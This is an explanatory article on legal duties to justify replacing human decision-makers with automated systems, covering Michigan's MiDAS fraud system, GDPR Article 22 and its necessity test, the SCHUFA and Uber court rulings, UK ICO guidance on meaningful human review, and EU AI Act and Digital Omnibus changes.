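# Legal duties to justify replacing human decision-makers with AI

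## What it means to justify handing a decision to a machine

A duty to justify is any legal rule that requires whoever replaces a human decision-maker with a machine to show a reason, obtain consent or follow a procedure. Such rules exist in data protection law, administrative law, labour law and the law on works councils. Hardly any legislature planned them as a set, and many are older than the AI systems they now apply to. Most of the decisions at stake are ordinary, such as who gets a loan, a job interview, a benefit payment or a fraud notice.

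Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency carried out one of the best-documented replacements of human decision-makers with software. In 2012 it laid off 400 full- and part-time employees, a third of its workforce, Bridge Michigan reported. A year later it switched on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), a $47 million computer system that looked for unemployment fraud and acted on what it found. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020) reconstructs the steps from court papers and interviews with lawyers. The program searched the records of employers and claimants and flagged suspected fraud. It sent a questionnaire to an online mailbox that most people opened only while they were drawing benefits, waited ten days, and then mailed a letter charging them with fraud. After a 30-day appeal period, it began taking money from wages and tax refunds.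 In most cases between 2013 and 2015, no employee looked at the file.

Claimants' lawyers worked out some of the program's rules. When an employer and a claimant disagreed, the program treated the employer's version as true. It also spread earnings over a whole quarter. Kevin Grifka earned $9,407.13 in 2015 before losing his job in early February, and the agency counted this as $723.62 for each of thirteen weeks, including the weeks he had spent out of work. When the agency rechecked some 22,000 of the fully automated findings, it upheld 1,462, according to Michigan Public's *Unemployment agency official reassigned after thousands wrongly accused of fraud* (2017). That is an error rate of 93 percent. Undark reports an error rate of 44 percent for another batch, in which staff had played some part.

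Most data protection rules on automated decisions apply only to solely automated ones, meaning decisions about a person in which no human plays a meaningful part. Human involvement is meaningful when the person taking part has the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome. Staff took some action on the files in the 44 percent batch, but that does not show they had all four, so adding a person may not be enough.

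MiDAS was crude compared with the AI systems of 2026, but decisions are handed over in the same way today. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that Michigan itself is among the states that have invested in AI to analyse cases and flag problems in SNAP, the federal food-assistance programme. In private lending, PYMNTS's *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* (2026) describes AI agents moving deeper into the mortgage process, where a human has historically made the loan decision.

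### Whom the law protects

A case like Michigan's can harm both the people the machine decides about and the people who used to decide. Carmelita Colvin is in the first group. Her former employer had told the agency, based on second-hand accounts, that she had quit her cleaning job, and in 2014 she received a demand for over $13,000. A judge dismissed the charge in early 2020, but by then she had lost a job at a sheriff's office because of it. The second group includes the fraud investigators whom the agency laid off.

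Colvin's interests and the investigators' overlapped only in part. Colvin needed a correct finding and had little reason to care whether a person or a program made it, while the investigators would have needed their jobs even if MiDAS had been right every time. But a rule that makes managers listen to staff can also help claimants, because someone who has spent years on fraud files knows how often employers' forms are wrong and can point out the problem before it harms a claimant.

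Data protection law is meant to protect people like Colvin by governing what organisations may do with information about individuals. Its tools include the necessity test and the impact assessment. The necessity test requires that automation be needed for a lawful purpose, and on the strict reading, automation fails the test if a less intrusive method would achieve that purpose. In an impact assessment, the organisation analyses in writing how a system will affect people before using it. Administrative law protects the same people, but only against public authorities. It keeps an agency within the powers the legislature gave it and lets a court check its reasons. Under either body of law, someone affected by a machine's decision may have a right to human review, which means a person reconsiders the decision at their request.

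Labour law protects individual employees, mainly by limiting the grounds on which an employer may dismiss them, while works council law protects the workforce as a whole. A company's employees elect a works council, called the CSE in France, which has statutory rights to receive information, give an opinion or, on some matters, withhold consent. Consultation requires the employer to inform employee representatives and hear their opinion before deciding, but the employer need not follow it. Under codetermination, the employer may not act on a matter until the works council agrees or an arbitration body decides.

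### Rules that resemble a duty to justify

A duty to justify, unlike a ban, lets an organisation hand a decision to a machine if it has the required reason, consent or paperwork. After the scandal, Michigan adopted a ban that prevents the agency from finding fraud without human verification (Associated Press, 2017), however good the agency argues its software is.

A duty to disclose is weaker than a duty to justify. It would have required Michigan to tell Colvin that a program had accused her, but she would still have received the same bill.

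Product safety rules govern the system and mainly bind its maker. They set requirements for accuracy, testing and documentation, and a system that meets them may be sold. They do not determine whether a particular office should give a particular decision to that system and lay off its caseworkers.

Another legal remedy is liability after harm, which Michigan's claimants did eventually get. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of them in January 2024, nearly nine years after the litigation began. MiDAS had wrongly accused around 40,000 people, some of whom lost their homes in the meantime. The prospect of such a settlement may make other agencies more careful, if the officials who choose the system expect to still be in their jobs when the money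 is due. But it does not require them to justify their choice to anyone beforehand.

### The argument and its five conditions

Premature delegation is handing a decision to an AI system before there is evidence that it decides at least as well as people do, or before anyone can find and undo its errors. Michigan's use of MiDAS was premature for both reasons. In one month of 2014, the agency using it received over 260,000 calls during business hours and left about 90 percent of them unanswered. Delegation can be premature even when a system decides better than the old staff on average, if people have no way to get its wrong decisions corrected.

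Under this definition, delegation isn't bad in itself. Once the evidence supports a system and its errors are reversible, holding it back also harms the people who keep getting slower or worse decisions from a person. Offices staffed by people make many mistakes. According to Blake, the national SNAP payment error rate, which counts both overpayments and underpayments, was 10.62 percent in fiscal year 2025.

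The case for judging duties by whether they slow premature delegation runs as follows:

1. Organisations will sometimes delegate too early if nothing stops them, because the savings come to them at once and many of the errors land on other people.
2. A legal duty prevents this only if it changes what the organisation does. It must either hold the system back until someone has shown that it is fit, or take it out again soon after it goes wrong.
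3. A duty can do that only when five conditions hold together. Remove any one of them, and an organisation can delegate just as early as before.
4. So a duty slows premature delegation only if it meets all five.

The five conditions are these:

1. The duty has to cover the decision. Otherwise an organisation can step outside it by rearranging the work, for instance by having an employee click through the machine's results.
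2. It has to apply before the change. Once the staff have left, their knowledge has gone with them, and managers find themselves defending a system that they have already paid for.
3. It has to ask whether the system is good enough, which means evidence about its errors set beside those of the people it replaces. A duty concerned only with severance pay or correct forms will let a bad system through as easily as a good one.
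4. Someone informed has to be able to invoke it, whether that is a claimant, a works council or a regulator. Colvin could hardly have objected to a rule inside a program she had never heard of.
5. A breach has to stop or reverse the change. If the worst outcome is a modest payment, the organisation can book it as a cost of automating and carry on.

The first premise is probably true of many organisations but certainly not all. In food assistance, a recent federal law will eventually make most states with payment error rates of at least 6 percent pay between 5 and 15 percent of benefit costs themselves, which gives them a strong reason to buy software that promises fewer errors. By contrast, *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) reports that officials at the US Department of Veterans Affairs said in July 2026 that AI would not replace the people who process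 claims. In the same report, a member of Congress passed on employees' complaints that the claims technology was producing incorrect information. So restraint exists without a duty to justify, although officials can withdraw such a promise whenever they want.

The third premise is harder to defend. A duty that doesn't test a system's quality can still slow its adoption, because complying takes time and money. But the delay affects good systems as well as bad ones, so any premature delegation it prevents is a by-product. People who think most current systems are unfit will accept the delay, while people who think most are already better than the humans they replace will see it as the main flaw in these duties. Which view is right depends on the decision and the system. A duty that tests fitness has the advantage that it can be applied without first settling whether most systems are fit.

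Two duties might together meet the conditions that neither meets alone. For example, a works council could obtain the test results before the launch, and a claimant could use them in court afterwards. But the works council would have to pass the results to the claimant, and the two have different lawyers and aims.

Meeting all five conditions does not guarantee that the duty will work, because someone must enforce it and pay for the staff it requires. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) attributes the view in its title to an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture, which runs SNAP at the federal level. A rule that depends on staff will do little in an office that has already let them go.

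### The GDPR and the AI Act

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's general law on personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Since May 2018 it has applied to companies and most public bodies, including firms outside the Union that offer goods or services to people inside it or monitor their behaviour there. An organisation must have one of a fixed set of legal grounds to use personal data, tell people how it uses their data, and keep to the purpose it declared. National authorities enforce the regulation. They can order an organisation to stop, and for the gravest breaches they can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The GDPR covers conventional software as well as AI, so a system like MiDAS would fall under it in Europe. Article 22, which restricts solely automated decisions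 with serious effects, contains the necessity test.

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, covers AI systems whether or not they use personal data. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text. The Act defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and it is doubtful whether MiDAS's fixed rules would qualify. Under Article 1, the Act aims both to promote the uptake of trustworthy AI and to protect health, safety and fundamental rights from AI, and these aims are in tension. The Act bans a few practices outright and puts its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" systems. These are either stand-alone systems for sensitive uses, such as employment and credit assessment, or components of regulated products, such as medical devices. Most of the requirements fall on the provider, who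 develops the system, and fewer on the deployer, who uses it. The Act is therefore largely a product safety law with some duties to justify. It leaves the GDPR almost unchanged, and member states may keep or pass laws that protect workers better.

The Act takes effect in stages. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, except the last, which comes from the 2026 amending law.

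| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibitions and general provisions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement begins |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems |
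| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a simplification law that the Council adopted on 29 June 2026, postponed them by sixteen months. According to its preamble, technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time, which would have raised the cost of complying. This is a fair reason for the delay, since a company can hardly prove that it meets an unfinished standard.

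The same law also has a less noticed exemption for systems already on the market. A high-risk system lawfully sold or put into service before the new date stays outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly, and the exemption covers later copies of the same type and model. An employer could therefore buy a hiring tool in 2029 that first went on sale in 2026, and neither the employer nor the seller would have to meet those requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The exemption falls well short of the condition that a duty apply before the change, and it rewards those who automate early. The GDPR has no such exemption for older systems, so for now it is the main source of the duty to justify.

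## When a decision counts as made by a machine

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect them about as seriously. Refusing someone a social benefit has a legal effect. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision with a similarly serious effect. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the restriction to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour solely on automated processing.

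Most of the disputes are about the word "solely". In 2017 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that human involvement must be more than a token review, so a decision is still solely automated if a clerk simply approves every result. Zwenne (2022) reproduces the guidelines' example of a program that in effect recommends a decision. If a person assesses the recommendation and weighs other factors before deciding, the decision is not solely automated.

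When Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a decision, the organisation needs one of the Article's exceptions and usually has to offer the affected person human review. Having a person sign off can take the decision outside the Article and remove both requirements, although the rest of the GDPR still applies. Paying a clerk to sign off may cost less than meeting either requirement, so the protection depends on how closely courts and regulators examine what the clerk does.

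### The credit score that was already a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that sells information about people's creditworthiness. It gives each person a score, which is the probability that they will repay, calculated from how people with similar characteristics behaved. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to determine who makes the decision when a lender acts on such a score.

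A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to delete entries she thought were wrong. The company told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

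SCHUFA argued that its score was only preparation for the lender's decision. On that view, SCHUFA had made no decision and owed OQ no explanation under the rules on automated decisions. The lender had made a decision, but it couldn't have explained the score, because lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. The CJEU thought this created a risk that companies would circumvent Article 22.

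The CJEU held that "decision" in Article 22 is broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the score automatically. The effects were serious enough because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, banks refused loans to consumers in almost all cases where the score was too low. The Court concluded that producing the score is itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA therefore needed an exception, and the Court left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provided one. The Court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition, so it binds a company even if nobody complains.

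The judgment changed the stage at which a court looks for human involvement. SCHUFA had pointed to the final step, where someone at the bank signs. The CJEU looked at the point where the outcome was practically settled and found no human involved. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* takes this to mean that bank staff made no difference, since they almost always followed the score. The Dutch government, in a paper for the country's parliament, the Staten-Generaal, likewise accepts that Article 22 can apply when a human takes the final decision.

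Part of the Court's reasoning is weaker when a bank builds its own score. The case involved three parties, and the Court reasoned that the lender lacked the information OQ wanted, which such a bank would have. The Court never said how much reliance is "strong", and "almost all cases" is the only measure in the judgment. It also did not rule that the lender's own refusal was solely automated.

Credit agencies can also reasonably complain that whether SCHUFA is making decisions now depends on how its customers use the score, which SCHUFA may not be able to see. Its score would have counted as a decision even if it had predicted repayment better than any loan officer. Accuracy matters only once a score counts as a decision. The CJEU held that a national law authorising such decisions must require the company to use appropriate statistical methods and minimise the risk of errors.

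### Uber's reviewers

Most organisations have both the software and its human reviewer in-house. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered that arrangement in April 2023, in three linked judgments on drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of one of the rulings, the drivers received a notice, lost much of their income and had no personal contact with the company. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* adds that Uber told them the decision was final.

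Uber argued that people had made these decisions. It said that its software flagged suspicious patterns, a specialist risk team investigated them, and two employees had to agree before an account was permanently closed. The Amsterdam District Court had accepted this argument in March 2021, in judgments that van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) discuss.

The appeal judges held that Uber's decisions were solely automated, even though people had reviewed them. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge its reviewers had, and nobody had talked to the drivers before the decisions were made. The barristers' chambers Fountain Court (2023) quotes the court's finding that the reviews were not much more than "a purely symbolic act".

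On paper, Uber's procedure looks better than most, since two people from a team set up for the purpose had to agree. Two courts reached opposite conclusions about the same procedure because the second wanted proof of what the reviewers contributed. In practice, a company that relies on human reviewers has to be able to show what they did.

Ola's case was simpler because, as LatestLaws reports, the District Court had already found that the company used an entirely automated system to make deductions from a driver's earnings. On appeal, the drivers of both companies got most of the information they had requested, according to Metikoš (2023) in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*. The appeal court also refused to let the companies cite trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain a decision, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*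 (2023).

The District Court later ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to explain the dismissal of two drivers, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to do so, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* by the drivers' union ADCU.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over a separate set of deactivations between 2018 and 2022. French drivers had complained, and CNIL, the French authority, passed the case on because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. The Dutch authority found that software had suspended drivers suspected of fraud or with low customer ratings, and had permanently removed some with persistently low ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), CNIL's announcement, describes a "complete absence of human intervention".

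Uber disputes this, saying that it never automated permanent deactivations and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber has appealed. It has also stopped the practices, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, so the rule did affect the company's conduct, but the fine came four years after the last incident.

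In *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* (Rechtspraak.nl), a collective action now before the Dutch courts, the claimants argue that Uber also makes solely automated decisions when it sets the pay for each ride and chooses the driver. Uber could hire more people to review deactivations, but it could hardly have someone review every ride while the passenger waits. If the claimants win, Uber will need an exception or a different system.

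### What regulators expect of the reviewer

Since 5 February 2026, British statute has defined a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, explained the phrase in draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The consultation on the draft closed in May, and in November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the final version as forthcoming.

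The draft covers the four elements of meaningful involvement as follows:

- **Competence.** The reviewer needs training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks.
- **Information.** The reviewer has to take into account the data and factors behind the decision.
- **Authority.** The reviewer needs the discretion to alter the decision and must be able to influence the outcome.
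- **Time.** The ICO does not list it separately, but nobody can take data into account without time to read them. It does insist on the right moment: the review has to come before the decision takes effect on the person.

The ICO wants reviewers to meet these criteria in every case. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the decisions nobody checks are still solely automated. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as involvement. The organisation should keep a record of what the human did, which is the evidence Uber lacked in the Amsterdam case. The ICO's example of sufficient involvement is an HR manager who reviews the lateness data from a clocking-in system and then decides to issue a warning.

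One part of the draft could become a loophole for older software. The ICO says that a system makes no decision of its own when it applies a simple rule that a person has set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. MiDAS also ran on fixed rules, and an agency in Michigan's position could argue that its managers had decided in advance to believe employers. That argument ought to fail, because MiDAS used its rules to determine whether a particular person had committed fraud, and the ICO treats an evaluation of personal information as a decision.

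The Dutch data protection authority published practical tools for reviewers in July 2025 (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Better decision-making with AI*, 2025). Its draft guidance also covers whether reviewers have real authority to overrule the system and whether they use it (Rijo, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, 2026). Whether they use it is the more useful question, since a manager can grant authority in a job description but discourage reviewers from using it.

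Public bodies have more latitude when they use software to choose whom to investigate. In its advice, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) accepted that they may do this without a specific statute if they have addressed the risk of discrimination beforehand and a person then meaningfully assesses each case. In a letter to the Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) added that serious consequences may follow only after that assessment. This is broadly consistent with the SCHUFA judgment, since a flag that stops a payment determines the outcome and one that only refers a file to an inspector does not. The Belastingdienst's reply lists among the regulator's concerns that the assessment does not always take place, or that the tax authority cannot yet prove that it does.

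The ICO's assessment of its draft (ICO, 2026) mentions evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The regulator also found that many employers using automated recruitment tools are probably making solely automated decisions, according to SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment*.

### Wider triggers

Some laws cover machines that influence a decision without making it alone. New York City's law on automated hiring tools covers those that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. Under the city's rules, this includes a score that counts for more than any other criterion. California's regulations, which businesses must follow from January 2027, cover technology that substantially replaces human decision-making. A system for a listed sensitive use can be exempt from the high-risk rules in the EU's AI Act if it does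 not materially influence the outcome, unless it profiles people.

Suppose a loan officer reads a credit score, studies the applicant's payslips and refuses the loan. If the officer's review is real, the refusal is not solely automated. The AI Act's high-risk rules would still cover the scoring system once they apply.

A wider trigger removes the incentive to hire a token reviewer, because having a reviewer no longer exempts the organisation from its duties. But it also gives the organisation no legal benefit for hiring a good reviewer, and it adds paperwork for tools that do little more than assist. The narrow trigger rewards organisations for hiring good reviewers, but only if someone checks that the reviewers are good. In Britain, the consequences are now milder whichever trigger applies. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* (2026) reports that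 the ICO describes the 2025 reform as turning a prohibition into a right of challenge. Most organisations that fail the test there must therefore provide safeguards but may continue automating.

### Three hard cases

A reviewer who spends thirty seconds on each file clears 120 files an hour. Neither the UK statute nor the ICO's draft sets a minimum time, and thirty seconds is plenty for some files. The HR manager could check three late arrivals in less. Kevin Grifka's file in Michigan is harder because MiDAS had spread his earnings over weeks when he was out of work. A reviewer could catch that quickly only if the screen showed the date he lost his job beside the weekly figures. Checking Carmelita Colvin's file would have required a phone call.

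Whether a decision counts as made by a machine depends on what the reviewer has to find out and whether they are allowed to spend longer on difficult files. If a quota prevents this, the reviewer has authority in name only, and the difficult decisions are solely automated, though the easy ones may not be. Since the organisation usually can't tell in advance which files are difficult, it is sensible to treat all the decisions as solely automated. The ICO gives similar advice to organisations that can't tell which people a decision will seriously affect.

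A reviewer who agrees with a system 99 percent of the time may look like a rubber stamp but be doing excellent work if the system is right 99 percent of the time. Suppose the system makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 wrong, and the reviewer overrules it 100 times. If the reviewer overrules exactly the 100 wrong decisions, every final decision is correct. If the reviewer overrules at random, about one override corrects an error and the other 99 introduce new ones. That leaves about 198 errors, nearly twice as many as the system would have made alone. In general, a reviewer who corrects *k* errors with these 100 overrides leaves 200 − 2*k* errors, so the review improves on the system only when more than half of the overrides are right.

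The agreement rate is the same in all of these cases, so it can't show whether the involvement is meaningful. An earlier ICO position, reported by Data Protection Report, is sounder because it was concerned with reviewers who routinely agree and also cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed the output. To test this, someone would have to plant files with known errors or have reviewers decide some cases before they see the machine's answer. The ICO's criteria don't require either.

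The SCHUFA judgment makes this case even harder, because the Court treated refusal "in almost all cases" as evidence that lenders drew strongly on the score, and a careful reviewer of an accurate system will also agree with it in almost all cases. The better reading is that frequent agreement is only evidence of reliance, which a company can rebut by showing that its reviewers reach their conclusions independently. Otherwise, the more accurate a system was, the more likely the law would be to treat it as the decision-maker. But a company that adds a poor reviewer to escape Article 22 may make worse decisions than its software would have made alone.

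Suppose an AI agent, meaning an AI system that carries out a task in several steps with little supervision, reviews a benefit claim and writes a half-page summary, which is all the caseworker reads. In Colvin's case, the agent might have accurately written that her former employer reported that she had quit, but left out that the employer was relying on second-hand accounts. Even a caseworker with ample time, training and authority could fail to notice the omission.

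Under the ICO's draft this is probably a solely automated decision, because the caseworker has considered only what the agent selected from the data. The reasoning in SCHUFA supports the same conclusion, because the summary, like the score, comes from a machine, and the person making the final decision relies heavily on it and cannot explain what went into it. A court could still distinguish the two, since SCHUFA's score was a prediction about OQ, while a plain summary with no recommendation may not evaluate anyone.

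When an official signs a decision based on a page written by an AI agent, no human may have weighed the evidence. There is a good objection to treating this as a decision made by a machine: ministers sign decisions based on a page from a civil servant and are still regarded as having made them. But in that case the civil servant has read the file, so a human has weighed the evidence.

Regulators have only begun to deal with this. *What new ICO and CMA guidance means*, by the law firm Knights, explains that the ICO's three criteria apply to agents as they do to other systems. In October 2026 the ICO asked for evidence on how businesses control their agents, and its director of technology regulation said that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Heaton, 2026, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*). That makes the company responsible for what the agent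 does, but it doesn't settle whether the caseworker took part in the decision. The safest arrangement for now is to have the agent link each statement to its source and have the caseworker open the documents behind the facts that matter. This checking takes up some of the time the agent saved, and most of it where the parties disagree about what happened.

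## The necessity test in data protection law

Article 22 of the GDPR forbids the solely automated decisions it covers unless an exception applies. An organisation that wants to make them has to get through these steps:

1. It needs one of three exceptions. Either the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, or EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent.
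2. If it relies on a contract or on consent, it must provide safeguards. At a minimum, the person can have a human intervene, express their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law has to lay down suitable safeguards of its own.
3. If the decision draws on sensitive data, for example about health or ethnicity, the organisation also needs the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.
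4. It must tell people that it makes such decisions about them and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The CJEU explained the last step in February 2025. As Rijo summarises the judgment, a company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. It can't refuse by citing a trade secret, and has to put that claim to a regulator or court instead. Three months later an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to comply. But this explanation covers how the machine decides, not why the company thought it needed one. The company has to give those reasons to the regulator, if asked. So an applicant who suspects that a person could have done the job has to complain before they can find out the company's reasons.

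Public bodies mostly rely on authorisation by law, because they seldom decide about people under a contract. Companies can use the consent or contract exceptions. Consent only counts if people are free to refuse it, so a lender that relies on it has to keep someone available to decide for customers who refuse or later withdraw consent. Consent is even harder for employers to rely on, since regulators doubt that job applicants and employees feel free to refuse. A company that wants one automated process for everybody therefore needs the contract exception, and has to show that automation is "necessary".

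### What "necessary" means

With enough staff, people could make nearly any decision that companies now leave to machines. Hardly any company could therefore use the exception if "necessary" meant that only a machine could decide, but nearly all could if it meant that automation saves money.

In their 2017 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities interpret the necessity test strictly. A company has to show that it needs automation, and it fails the test if another effective and less intrusive method would achieve the same goal. The authorities accept that the volume of decisions can make it impractical to involve people routinely. Their example is an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for an open position. It may find that it can't practically identify suitable candidates unless software first sifts out the irrelevant applications, in which case automation may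 be necessary for drawing up a shortlist.

If an employer receives 30,000 applications and a recruiter needs five minutes for each, reviewing them takes 2,500 hours, or more than six weeks for ten full-time recruiters. That is slow and expensive, but possible. With 3,000 applications, the same recruiters would finish within a week, and the employer would have a much weaker case that automation is necessary. The guidelines don't set a threshold, so each company has to guess how much delay and expense a regulator will expect it to accept.

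The CJEU has interpreted almost the same words in the GDPR's general rule that lets companies use personal data when a contract requires it. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), it held that the use must be objectively indispensable for a purpose that is integral to what the customer contracted for, and that there must be no workable, less intrusive alternative. It isn't enough that the contract mentions the use or that the use is helpful. In January 2025 the Court applied this test to the French railway company SNCF, which made online customers choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame". The Court found this unnecessary for a contract to carry someone by train, because the company could greet everyone neutrally. Article 22 covers riskier uses of data than this, so it would be odd if "necessary" were a weaker test there.

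The exception is also limited to entering into and performing a contract. Choosing whom to hire or lend to fits well within that limit, but removing someone fits less well. A platform that removes a driver for suspected fraud, for example, would have to argue that policing fraud is part of performing its contract with that driver.

### The Commission's proposal

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. The part on the AI Act became law in the summer of 2026, but the part that amends the GDPR is still under negotiation. The Commission's draft of that part proposed two changes to Article 22, and the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a later negotiating text based on the draft, includes both.

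The first change reversed the structure of the rule. At present a person has the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, with three exceptions. The Commission's version would allow an organisation to make such a decision, but only where one of the same exceptions applies. EDRi's *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), a paper by a European network of digital rights groups, objects that this would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The two versions forbid the same decisions, but courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly and might read the conditions of a permission more generously. The Commission's wording was clearer in one respect, because the word "right" suggests that a person has to invoke it, a misreading that the CJEU had to correct in the SCHUFA case.

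The second and more important change is a clause the Commission added to the contract exception, under which automation could be necessary "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise" than by machine.

A lender can't sensibly lend without judging whether the borrower will repay, so some decision is necessary for the contract. On the strict reading, the lender has to justify both making that decision and having a machine make it. With the Commission's clause, it would only have to justify making the decision. The word "necessary" would stay in the Article, but it would mostly apply to the decision rather than the automation.

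The Commission's stated reason was legal certainty. Since 2018, companies have worked with the vague word "necessary" and with guidelines that don't bind courts, and they may learn only years later that a regulator disagrees. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026), who supports the reform, calls the clause the Commission's most useful clarification of Article 22.

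Another argument for the clause is that a lender that has to pay someone to study every application for a €300 loan may stop offering loans of that size, which would not help the applicants. The safeguards would also stay the same. A refused applicant could still have a person intervene, so the clause would remove only the requirement to consider using a person from the start.

EDRi replies that the clause would significantly expand companies' discretion. A firm can already make automation necessary to some extent by how it designs its service. Suppose a lender advertises a decision within sixty seconds. No employee can read three months of bank statements in that time, so the lender can claim that its contract wouldn't work without a machine, although it chose the time limit itself. Similarly, an employer can let people apply with one click and then argue that it needs automation to handle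 its 30,000 applications.

Neither claim should succeed on the reasoning in the Meta case. A loan contract is about money, and a fast answer is a convenience the lender advertises. This isn't entirely obvious, because a customer whose boiler has just broken may be paying for speed as much as for money. But a court can at least examine the claim under the present rule. Under the Commission's clause, the lender wouldn't need to design anything, because it wouldn't matter that a person could have made the decision.

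The argument from legal certainty supports having a clear rule, but not this rule in particular. The Commission could have written the authorities' test into the Article, or set a number of applications above which a company may automate. Its clause would have given companies certainty mainly by allowing most of them to automate. The argument from scale is stronger, but it applies much more to the €300 loan than to a mortgage, and the clause treated them the same.

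### What the Council did with the clause

The European Parliament and the Council, where member state governments negotiate, must both agree to the Commission's proposal. The country holding the Council's six-month presidency drafts the compromises. Cyprus held the presidency until the end of June 2026, and Ireland took over in July.

| Date | Text | Form of the rule | Can automation be necessary if a person could decide? |
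|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2018 | GDPR | Right, with exceptions | Not addressed |
| November 2025 | Commission proposal | Permission, with conditions | Yes, in Article 22 |
| February 2026 | Council, first compromise | GDPR wording kept | Not addressed |
| April 2026 | Council, second compromise | Right, with exceptions | Yes, but only in the preamble |
| May 2026 | Council, revised compromise | Right, with exceptions | Yes, but only in the preamble |

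The Council of the EU's first compromise text, the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February, dropped all the changes to Article 22. EDRi welcomed their removal in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

Ten days earlier, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, had issued Joint Opinion 2/2026 on the package. They pushed back hardest on a proposed new definition of personal data. The Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The definition also matters for Article 22, because the GDPR doesn't cover information that isn't personal data.

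Cyprus went back to the joint opinion when it prepared its second text. According to the Council of the EU's explanatory note from April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), Cyprus kept the structure of a prohibition with limited exceptions, as several governments had asked, and left the three exceptions as they are in the GDPR. It restored the Commission's idea in recital 38, one of the explanatory paragraphs in the preamble. The revised text of 21 May took the same approach. Barczentewicz, who would have preferred the clause in the Article, confirms that it appears only in the recital.

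A recital helps courts interpret a law, but under CJEU case law it cannot justify departing from the law's articles. The effect of the move therefore depends on what the recital adds to the meaning of "necessary".

Under recital 38, a company doesn't have to show that only a machine could make the decision. This is consistent with the 2017 guidelines, where the overwhelmed employer could also have hired more recruiters. The recital also allows a company to automate even though a human could decide. A regulator can read this to mean that the availability of a human doesn't by itself rule out automation, and could then still examine whether people would have done the job effectively and less intrusively. That examination would have been much harder to justify if the Commission's clause had stayed in the Article.

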